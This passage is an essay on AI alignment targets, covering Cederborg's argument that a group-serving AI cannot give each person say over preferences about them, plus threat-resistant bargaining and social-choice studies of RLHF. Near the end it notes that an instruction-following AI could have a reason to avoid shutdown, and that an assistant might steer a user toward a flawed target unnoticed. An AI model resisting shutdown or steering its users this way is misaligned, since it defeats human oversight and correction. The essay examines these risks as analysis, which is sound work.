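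The obvious repair is to let people reject hostile wishes about them before the Advocates take those wishes on. Steve would then have both a world of his own and a say over preferences about him. But like Cederborg's rule, this repair wouldn't stop a man from creating minds and torturing them for his own pleasure. Separate worlds might make this problem worse, because he would no longer need anybody's agreement. Someone would have to write a law against cruelty that applies in every utopia.

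### Bargaining that doesn't reward threats

Some bargaining rules reward people for being able to do damage. Suppose Ann and Steve can earn 10 by working together and divide it however they like. Ann could also break Steve's windows, which would cost him 8 and her 1. Adam and Ehud Kalai's *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2013) proposes the coco value, which gives each person half of the 10 and then adjusts for who could harm the other more. Breaking the windows would put Ann 7 ahead of Steve, so the coco value moves half of that, 3.5, from his share to hers.

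The ROSE ("random order, surplus extraction") value is meant to prevent this. A researcher who writes as Diffractor introduced it in *Threat-Resistant Bargaining Megapost* (2022). In a simple case like this one, we can imagine that a coin toss decides who leads. The leader takes all the gains from a deal, and the other person gets only what he would have had if the leader had acted for her own benefit without trying to pressure him. Each person's share is the average over the two outcomes. Ann gains nothing from broken windows in themselves, so without a deal she would leave the windows alone. Steve therefore gets 0 when she leads and 10 when he does, or 5 on average.

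Now suppose that Ann enjoys breaking Steve's windows enough that it is worth 2 to her after the cost. Without a deal she would break them, so she would get 2 and Steve would get −8. When she leads, she gets 18 and he gets −8. When he leads, she gets 2 and he gets 8.

| | Ann | Steve |
|---|---|---|
| Coco value, Ann only threatens | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| ROSE value, Ann only threatens | 5 | 5 |
| Coco value, Ann enjoys it | 10 | 0 |
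| ROSE value, Ann enjoys it | 10 | 0 |

The ROSE value protects Steve completely against a bluff but not at all against sincere hostility, because it is designed to identify threats by what Ann would do if she weren't trying to get anything out of him. If she hated him, she would hurt him anyway.

A related paper, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, 2022), has the same limit. It considers people who send representatives to bargain for them, and who can tell those representatives to treat some harmless event as if it were the real damage. Ann's representative might then threaten to tear up a drawing of Steve's windows, and Steve's representative would concede as much as if the threat were to break the windows themselves. If the talks fail, the drawing is torn up and the windows stay intact. Ann will agree to this if she only wants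 the concession, but not if she wants the windows broken.

Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé went further in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). They showed that, under certain assumptions, parties who act through programs that can read each other's code will each get at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. This guarantee is useful to two drivers who both want to avoid a crash. But if Gregg wants nothing more than to see Steve in Hell, then Steve in Hell is an efficient outcome, and the guarantee does not protect Steve from it.

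To protect Steve from sincere hatred, a bargaining rule would have to be based on what Ann would do if she didn't hate him. This is easy to work out for the windows. If her enjoyment doesn't count, breaking them only makes her worse off by 1, so she doesn't break them, and she and Steve split the 10 equally. But the rule then excludes one of Ann's preferences about Steve, and somebody has to decide which preferences to exclude.

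## 2025 to 2026: the claim that no AI serving a group can give each person this say

Every design so far has had a fault, and most repairs have introduced a new one. In January 2025 Cederborg argued in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that these faults have a common cause, which is that an AI can't both do what a group wants and give each member a meaningful say over which preferences about her it adopts. If he is right, a fairer aggregation procedure won't help Steve, because the problem comes from trying to serve a group at all.

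### A mild majority and a picky man

Cederborg begins with rules that meet the Condorcet criterion, a standard requirement in voting theory that a rule choose any option that would beat every other in a one-on-one vote. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and, other things being equal, mildly prefer that the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. That option beats every other by 51 to 49, so the AI hurts the minority, even though the minority cares far more about the outcome. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant's version of the criterion, in which people vote on lotteries over outcomes, gives the same result because the majority's favourite lottery always produces its favourite outcome.

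Elections don't normally end this way. Cederborg's explanation is that persecuting half a country could start a civil war, and a majority that barely cares won't risk one. A powerful AI removes that risk. The parliament's imagined lottery restores some of it, so the mild majority would give way at once, but the same lottery lets a hateful 1% take over.

The result depends heavily on the 51% agreeing about everything. If a few of them want a lake more than they want to hurt anyone, and the rest of the majority doesn't want the lake, the minority can join those few in supporting a plan with a lake and no punishment, which then beats the punishment. Four billion people rarely agree on everything, so mild hostility alone probably wouldn't win. Cederborg suspects that extrapolation might make solid majorities more important, especially if many people turn out to value sharing the majority's values.

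He also considers adding up everyone's utilities, which requires a common scale. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord discussed a way to set one in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020). The method rescales each person's utilities so that everyone's have the same variance, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average.

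Suppose there are n options, and Bob gives one of them a utility of 1 and all the others 0. His average utility is 1/n, and his standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is √(n − 1)/n. If we divide his utilities by that number to make the standard deviation 1, his best and worst options are n/√(n − 1) apart, which is roughly √n. For someone whose utilities are evenly spread from worst to best, the gap is never more than √12, or about 3.46.

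| Number of options | Bob's gap | Gap with evenly spread utilities | People Bob can outvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 2 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 3.46 | 288 |
| 8 × 10^20 | 28 billion | 3.46 | about 8 billion |

The last column assumes the worst case for Bob, in which everyone else agrees on the best option and ranks his last. Once there are more than about 8 × 10^20 options, he beats the rest of humanity.

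An AI could easily have that many options. Cederborg imagines it choosing a successor in which each person has a delegate with anywhere from 0 to 10^20 votes, so the votes of just two people can be set in about 10^40 ways. The scale works much better for its other use, in which one person weighs several moral theories against each other. She might have ten actions to choose from, and a theory that approves of only one of them would then have almost no advantage.

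A picky person like Bob is dangerous when the only option he accepts is terrible for other people, and Cederborg admits that it is hard to predict what such an unusual mind would ask for. A man who cared only about the order of one pack of cards would accept about one option in 8 × 10^67, so he would outvote everyone too, but the AI could satisfy him by arranging the cards. If two equally picky people wanted different options, they would cancel each other out, and everyone else would choose between the two options.

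The designers could prevent this by scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1. Bob would then count for no more than anyone else, and a mild majority would no longer beat a desperate minority of nearly the same size. But a large enough crowd could still outvote Steve, as Hare's spectators could.

### Dave's knuckles

Cederborg uses the term Group AI for any AI that can be described as doing what a group wants. He thinks the differences between Condorcet rules, variance scaling and PCEV are details from Steve's point of view. An AI using any of them takes all its preferences about Steve from the group, gives him a negligible say in them and can do anything to him.

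What they lack is SPADI, the meaningful influence over preferences about oneself that the 2023 rule was meant to give each person. Both terms have many unclear cases, so Cederborg builds his proof on one that he considers clear. It is the case of Dave, with everything that could confuse the issue taken out:

- The AI gets its goal entirely from billions of people, including Dave.
- Dave wants to go on being someone who likes to crack his knuckles, and everyone else wants him to stop being that sort of person.
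- They disagree about nothing else. For example, they all agree on how much each person should own.
- They agree that everyone feels equally strongly about the knuckles, and that the will of the group is to put a stop to it.
- Nobody has relevant wishes about how to settle such questions. No one cares about individual autonomy, or about doing what the group wants.
- The AI can change Dave without side effects, and nobody would see this as a violation of his rights.

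The proof has three steps:

1. Every Group AI changes Dave. An AI that left him alone wouldn't be doing what this group wants, on any reasonable definition.
2. No AI with SPADI changes him. The change isn't a means to anything else, so an AI that made it must have adopted a preference about Dave over which he had no control.
3. Therefore no Group AI has SPADI.

The reasoning is valid. If two kinds of design must act differently in even one possible case, no design can be both kinds, however often they act alike. Cederborg compares this with a world where everyone cares only about maximizing cheesecake. A Group AI, an AI with SPADI and a machine built to maximize cheesecake would all do the same thing there but would still be different designs.

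### Can a group want to leave Dave alone?

One objection to the first step is that what a group wants may be whatever results from combining its members' wishes by fair rules. A country, for example, is still a democracy when a court strikes down a popular law. If fair rules let people decide about their own knuckles, an AI that leaves Dave alone is doing what the group wants. MPCEV combines everyone's wishes by a rule that treats them all alike, so it would count as a Group AI in this sense.

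Cederborg's stipulations are meant to block this. Even Dave agrees about what the group wants, and nobody in the group wants a rule that protects individuals, so any such rule would have to come from the designers. This is convincing as a point about ordinary speech. If everyone in a choir except Steve wants him to stop humming between songs, and Steve agrees that the choir wants him to stop, then the choir does want that. But this makes the result largely a matter of definition. It gives us a reason not to describe MPCEV as doing what the group wants, but no reason to reject it. Cederborg would accept that, since he is trying to persuade people to give up on serving the group.

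The definition of a Group AI is also narrow. In the comments under *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, someone proposed "Coherent Extrapolation of Equanimous Volition", in which the delegates lose any wish for other people to be worse off. They could still want Dave to stop cracking his knuckles, but not to suffer. Cederborg answered that this isn't a Group AI, but is still very bad for individuals because nobody has a say over the preferences about her. Some delegates would still want heretics punished, like the man who thinks an AI is unethical if it spares them. So a design can stop being a Group AI by filtering out a few wishes, but Steve may be no better off, because what matters to him is whether it has SPADI.

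Dave's case differs from Sen's theorem, which sets personal rights against a preference that everybody shares. Dave disagrees with the others, so there is no unanimous preference for changing him, and an AI can respect him by leaving him alone without violating the Pareto principle, though this disappoints everyone else. Sen's example of the prude and the lewd man is a better test of whether SPADI conflicts with the wishes of a whole group. If the AI ignores what each man wants for the other, it chooses an outcome that both like less than an alternative, as Dworkin's rule did. But if each man approves of the AI counting the other's wish about him, the AI can do what they both want without taking away anyone's say.

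### Influence or a veto?

The second step treats meaningful influence as if it were a veto. An AI could count each person's vote a billion times on questions about herself. Dave could then outvote nearly a billion opponents, which is vastly more say than PCEV gives him. He still loses in Cederborg's case because almost 8 billion people oppose him. Most of us would call a billion votes meaningful influence, but this AI still changes Dave, as a Group AI must. It is arguably a Group AI, since giving extra votes to the people most affected is a familiar way for groups to decide.

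Cederborg could reply that influence isn't meaningful if it fails when everyone is against you, because that is when you need it most. This is a good reply, but it means that SPADI requires a veto, at least when everyone else in the group is on the other side. That makes his claim less surprising, because if one person can veto what everyone else wants for her, the AI won't always do what the group wants.

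### Could humanity choose the rule itself?

Yudkowsky expected humanity to add its own bill of rights at the stage after CEV's initial dynamic. If enough people, once extrapolated, wanted each person to control the preferences about herself, a Group AI could give them that by building a successor with SPADI. The proof rules this out only for Dave's neighbours, who don't care about autonomy at all.

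Many real people would object to an AI changing a man's tastes against his will, even if his habit annoyed them. So Dave's case shows that a Group AI can't guarantee Steve a say, but it doesn't show that Steve would fail to get one. His say would depend on other people wanting him to have it and on the procedure letting them choose that. In PCEV, the fanatics' delegates could demand large concessions in return for agreeing.

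Cederborg draws the much stronger conclusion that without SPADI, Steve has no reason to think the AI will want to help him rather than hurt him, so its success would be extremely bad for him in expectation. He adds that this holds even if nobody can describe how things would go wrong.

That goes too far. A baby has no influence over what her parents want for her, but we know that most parents want their babies to do well. Steve can have the same kind of evidence about what people want for strangers, even if it turns out to be bad news and even though a procedure like PCEV can give the worst people the most power. Cederborg has a stronger argument when he cites the years that PCEV's flaw went unnoticed. Given how much harm a powerful AI could do, even a small chance of another hidden flaw is a strong reason to want SPADI, though it doesn't prove that every AI without SPADI is a bad bet.

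### A man and his cells

Cederborg thinks many people resist his argument because they mistakenly imagine the group as a being that already exists and would object if an AI hurt its members. He compares a group and its members to a man and his cells, which are different kinds of thing, so what is good for one may be bad for the other. If a man wanted a computer to run a copy of his mind and did not want his body to survive the copying, an AI that did what he wanted would kill every one of his cells. Nobody would take this as a sign that the AI had extrapolated him badly.

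He also argues that if we extrapolate a person by changing nothing, we get the original person, who can tell us whether a later version misrepresents him. But if we change nothing about 8 billion people, we just have 8 billion people who disagree. Until someone picks a way to settle their disagreements, there is nobody to complain that the designers picked the wrong way.

This is right about the missing group, but the comparison with cells exaggerates how far a group's wishes can depart from its members'. Cells don't want anything, whereas a group's wishes come from its members, and most procedures won't choose an outcome if every member prefers the same alternative to it. This gives members some protection that cells lack, though it doesn't help a member who stands alone, like Dave.

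### Letting an extrapolated person choose

If nobody can be trusted to choose the procedure, designers might extrapolate one person, whom Cederborg calls Tim, and let this wiser version of him decide how the AI combines everyone's wishes.

Cederborg replies that choosing a procedure for combining wishes isn't a technical problem. If the designers asked Tim for the mass of the electron, a badly extrapolated but clever Tim might still get it right, because he could check his answer against the world. He can't check his choice of procedure that way. PCEV is a valid answer to the question of which procedure to use, so if Tim chose it, he wouldn't have made a mistake that more intelligence could correct. The designers also can't ask him to find the procedure that an ideal Tim would choose, because they already define an ideal Tim as the extrapolated Tim.

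If the designers tell Tim to choose a Group AI, then by Cederborg's argument neither Steve nor the original Tim gets a say. They could instead tell him to choose a design with SPADI. Either way, they still have to make the main decision, which is what to ask for, even if they delegate the details.

Cederborg shows that intelligence alone won't protect Steve, but Tim may also be kind. A kind Tim who could foresee the lesser punishment would reject PCEV because he would hate the result. Steve would then be relying on Tim's goodwill and on the quality of the extrapolation. This is risky, but some people might prefer it to relying on 8 billion strangers.

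A corrigible AI, one that lets its designers correct it, could help in a similar way by warning them that their target leads to something they would hate. Like a last judge, it could be added to a project with any target. But the designers must first define corrigibility well enough, and if they get it wrong, they won't have a corrigible AI to help them try again.

### An AI that follows instructions

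Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, doubted that anyone would give the first general AIs a goal like CEV. He thinks an AI that follows instructions is more likely and safer. Another commenter, Noosphere89, agreed, as long as AI doesn't make attacking too much easier than defending.

Cederborg had answered that an obedient AI could be a step towards CEV. He then considered how people might use one to find a better target. If they asked it directly what all of humanity deeply wants, it could answer only if it already had a way of settling disagreements between people, so its designers would have to solve that problem before they built it. They could instead use it as an assistant that doesn't know what a good target is, but Cederborg worries that if its idea of "explaining" something were slightly off, it might talk its user into PCEV without noticing anything wrong.

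This second worry seems exaggerated. An assistant that could do arithmetic could point out that a hateful 1% can take the whole future under PCEV, and its user could see for himself that this is bad. Cederborg allows that such an assistant might help a great deal, but he claims we can't count on it.

We also can't count on having plenty of time to check an AI's goal before launch. Suppose an obedient AI has shut down every rival project and takes its orders from the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members each have a veto. They agree on a goal for a more powerful AI and would like to check it for a few more years. Then a political movement that rejects the plan looks likely to win power in one of the five countries. The others must launch now or risk never being able to. Cederborg calls this internal time pressure, and it could lead sensible people to launch something they haven't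 checked.

Herd agreed that it would be unsafe to assume an obedient AI could solve these problems, but he thought instruction-following deserved attention first because it is roughly what developers are aiming for now. He also said that an AI must put new instructions ahead of old ones, or it might refuse to listen to anything that interfered with its current task. But he added that if hearing new instructions is its top priority, it has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it couldn't hear them afterward.

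Herd's order of priorities is reasonable, but an obedient AI doesn't give Steve a say either. If it obeys Carol, it takes its preferences about Steve from her, and he has to hope that she is kind or that some law restrains her.

Noosphere89 also objected in a comment that combining people's values always brings in the designer's. Cederborg replied that he was discussing AIs that really serve a group, not AIs that serve one person under a misleading name. This doesn't fully answer the objection, which also applies to sincere designers. Cederborg makes much the same point when he argues that a group has no will until someone defines it.

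### How much influence is meaningful?

Cederborg doesn't say how to measure influence, but economists and computer scientists have begun to measure it in today's AI systems. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) study reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a chatbot on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model on the pooled comparisons. The researchers assume that each person's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. They then calculate how much better or worse off each person would be with a given model than with one that picked answers at random.

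Several of their tools could serve as measures of a person's say:

- Her *option set* is everything she could bring about by changing her own answers while everyone else's stay the same.
- A *participation externality* is how much one person gains or loses because the developer included another person's data.
- A *marginal externality* is the effect on someone of giving slightly more weight to one person's answer to one question.
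- A *welfare floor* is a level below which the developer won't let anyone's total welfare fall.

We can apply these tools to Dave, although Wojtowicz and colleagues don't sort questions by whom they are about. Under a Group AI, his option set on the knuckle question contains only one result, because the AI changes him whatever he says. If he has a veto, the set contains both results. This suggests defining Dave as having full SPADI if, on every question about him, his option set contains both answers, whatever other people want.

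The participation externality is less useful. It measures how much Dave gains from the AI including his own wishes, which is nothing under a Group AI. But a man with a complete veto whom nobody wants to change also gains nothing, since the AI would have left him alone anyway. The measure therefore reflects the difference someone's wishes happen to make, not the power he has. The marginal externality has the same weakness.

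A welfare floor protects people without giving them any say. It applies to a person's total welfare, so the AI could change Dave and compensate him with something else he wants. A floor of zero is always possible, because a model that answers at random gives everyone exactly zero. For Steve, though, a floor equivalent to a coin toss over whether to punish him is poor protection.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove a theorem favorable to SPADI. It shows that nobody can gain by lying about her preferences if the AI settles each question separately, an extra vote for an option never counts against it, and a unanimous vote always wins. They don't discuss a rule that lets Dave alone decide questions about Dave, but such a rule meets these conditions, so the theorem covers it.

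The theorem's positive result depends on people caring about each question separately. This excludes Ann's wish for Steve and Bob to get the same treatment and Steve's wish for a shirt that matches hers, so the theorem avoids the problem Gibbard found with shirts by assuming that nobody has such preferences.

Rules between a veto and an ordinary vote also meet the conditions. The AI could draw lots on each question about Dave, giving him a fixed chance of deciding it and splitting the rest among everyone else. If his chance is 1 in 8 billion, he has no more say over himself than anyone else has. A 99% chance looks like meaningful influence over any one question, but if other people want to make 100 different changes to him and the AI draws lots separately for each, he has only a 37% chance of avoiding them all. A measure of influence therefore has to cover all the decisions about a person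 together.

Ordinary training gives people no special say over questions about themselves. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, each person does as well with the trained model as with one that answers each question by picking a participant at random and copying her choice. If participants always choose the answer they like better, and each is equally likely to be picked on every question, the result is equivalent to a random dictatorship. In this idealized case, today's standard method comes close to actually holding the lottery that PCEV's delegates imagine.

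They also prove that a random dictatorship can do arbitrarily badly compared with maximizing total welfare. The worst cases occur when a person or a small group cares intensely about something and the overwhelming majority weakly prefers the opposite. Steve is in this position if most people would mildly like to change his character.

They found that such cases generally didn't arise in data on four subjects: who should get a kidney, where a charity should send food, whom a driverless car should spare, and which chatbot answers people like. This is only slightly reassuring for Steve, because people were mostly judging imaginary patients and pedestrians or pieces of text, not deciding what an AI should do to another participant.

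Even in the chatbot data, which covered 2,387 people, some did worse than they would have with a model that answered at random. This happened under ordinary training, under a random dictatorship and when the model maximized total welfare. A welfare floor prevented these losses but lowered average welfare, mostly because it protected a small number of people. At least for a chatbot, then, we can calculate how much protecting a minority lowers average welfare.

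The option set seems to be the most usable measure of SPADI. To apply it, someone must first list the questions that are about Dave, which is as hard now as it was for Sen and Gibbard.

### Where CEV stands in 2026

Few people now recommend CEV as the goal of the first very capable AI, and Yudkowsky himself doesn't. Its remaining defenders mostly value it as a reference point for sharing AI's benefits fairly, once somebody knows how to build a powerful AI safely. Most practical work goes into AIs that follow instructions and have whatever other values their developers train into them.

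Research on combining many people's preferences is active, but it mostly concerns how to train current systems. Wojtowicz and colleagues build on Harsanyi's and Gibbard's work on social choice, not on CEV. In 2025 Cederborg wrote that nobody was working full time on analysing targets like CEV, and that nobody he had told this to had disagreed.
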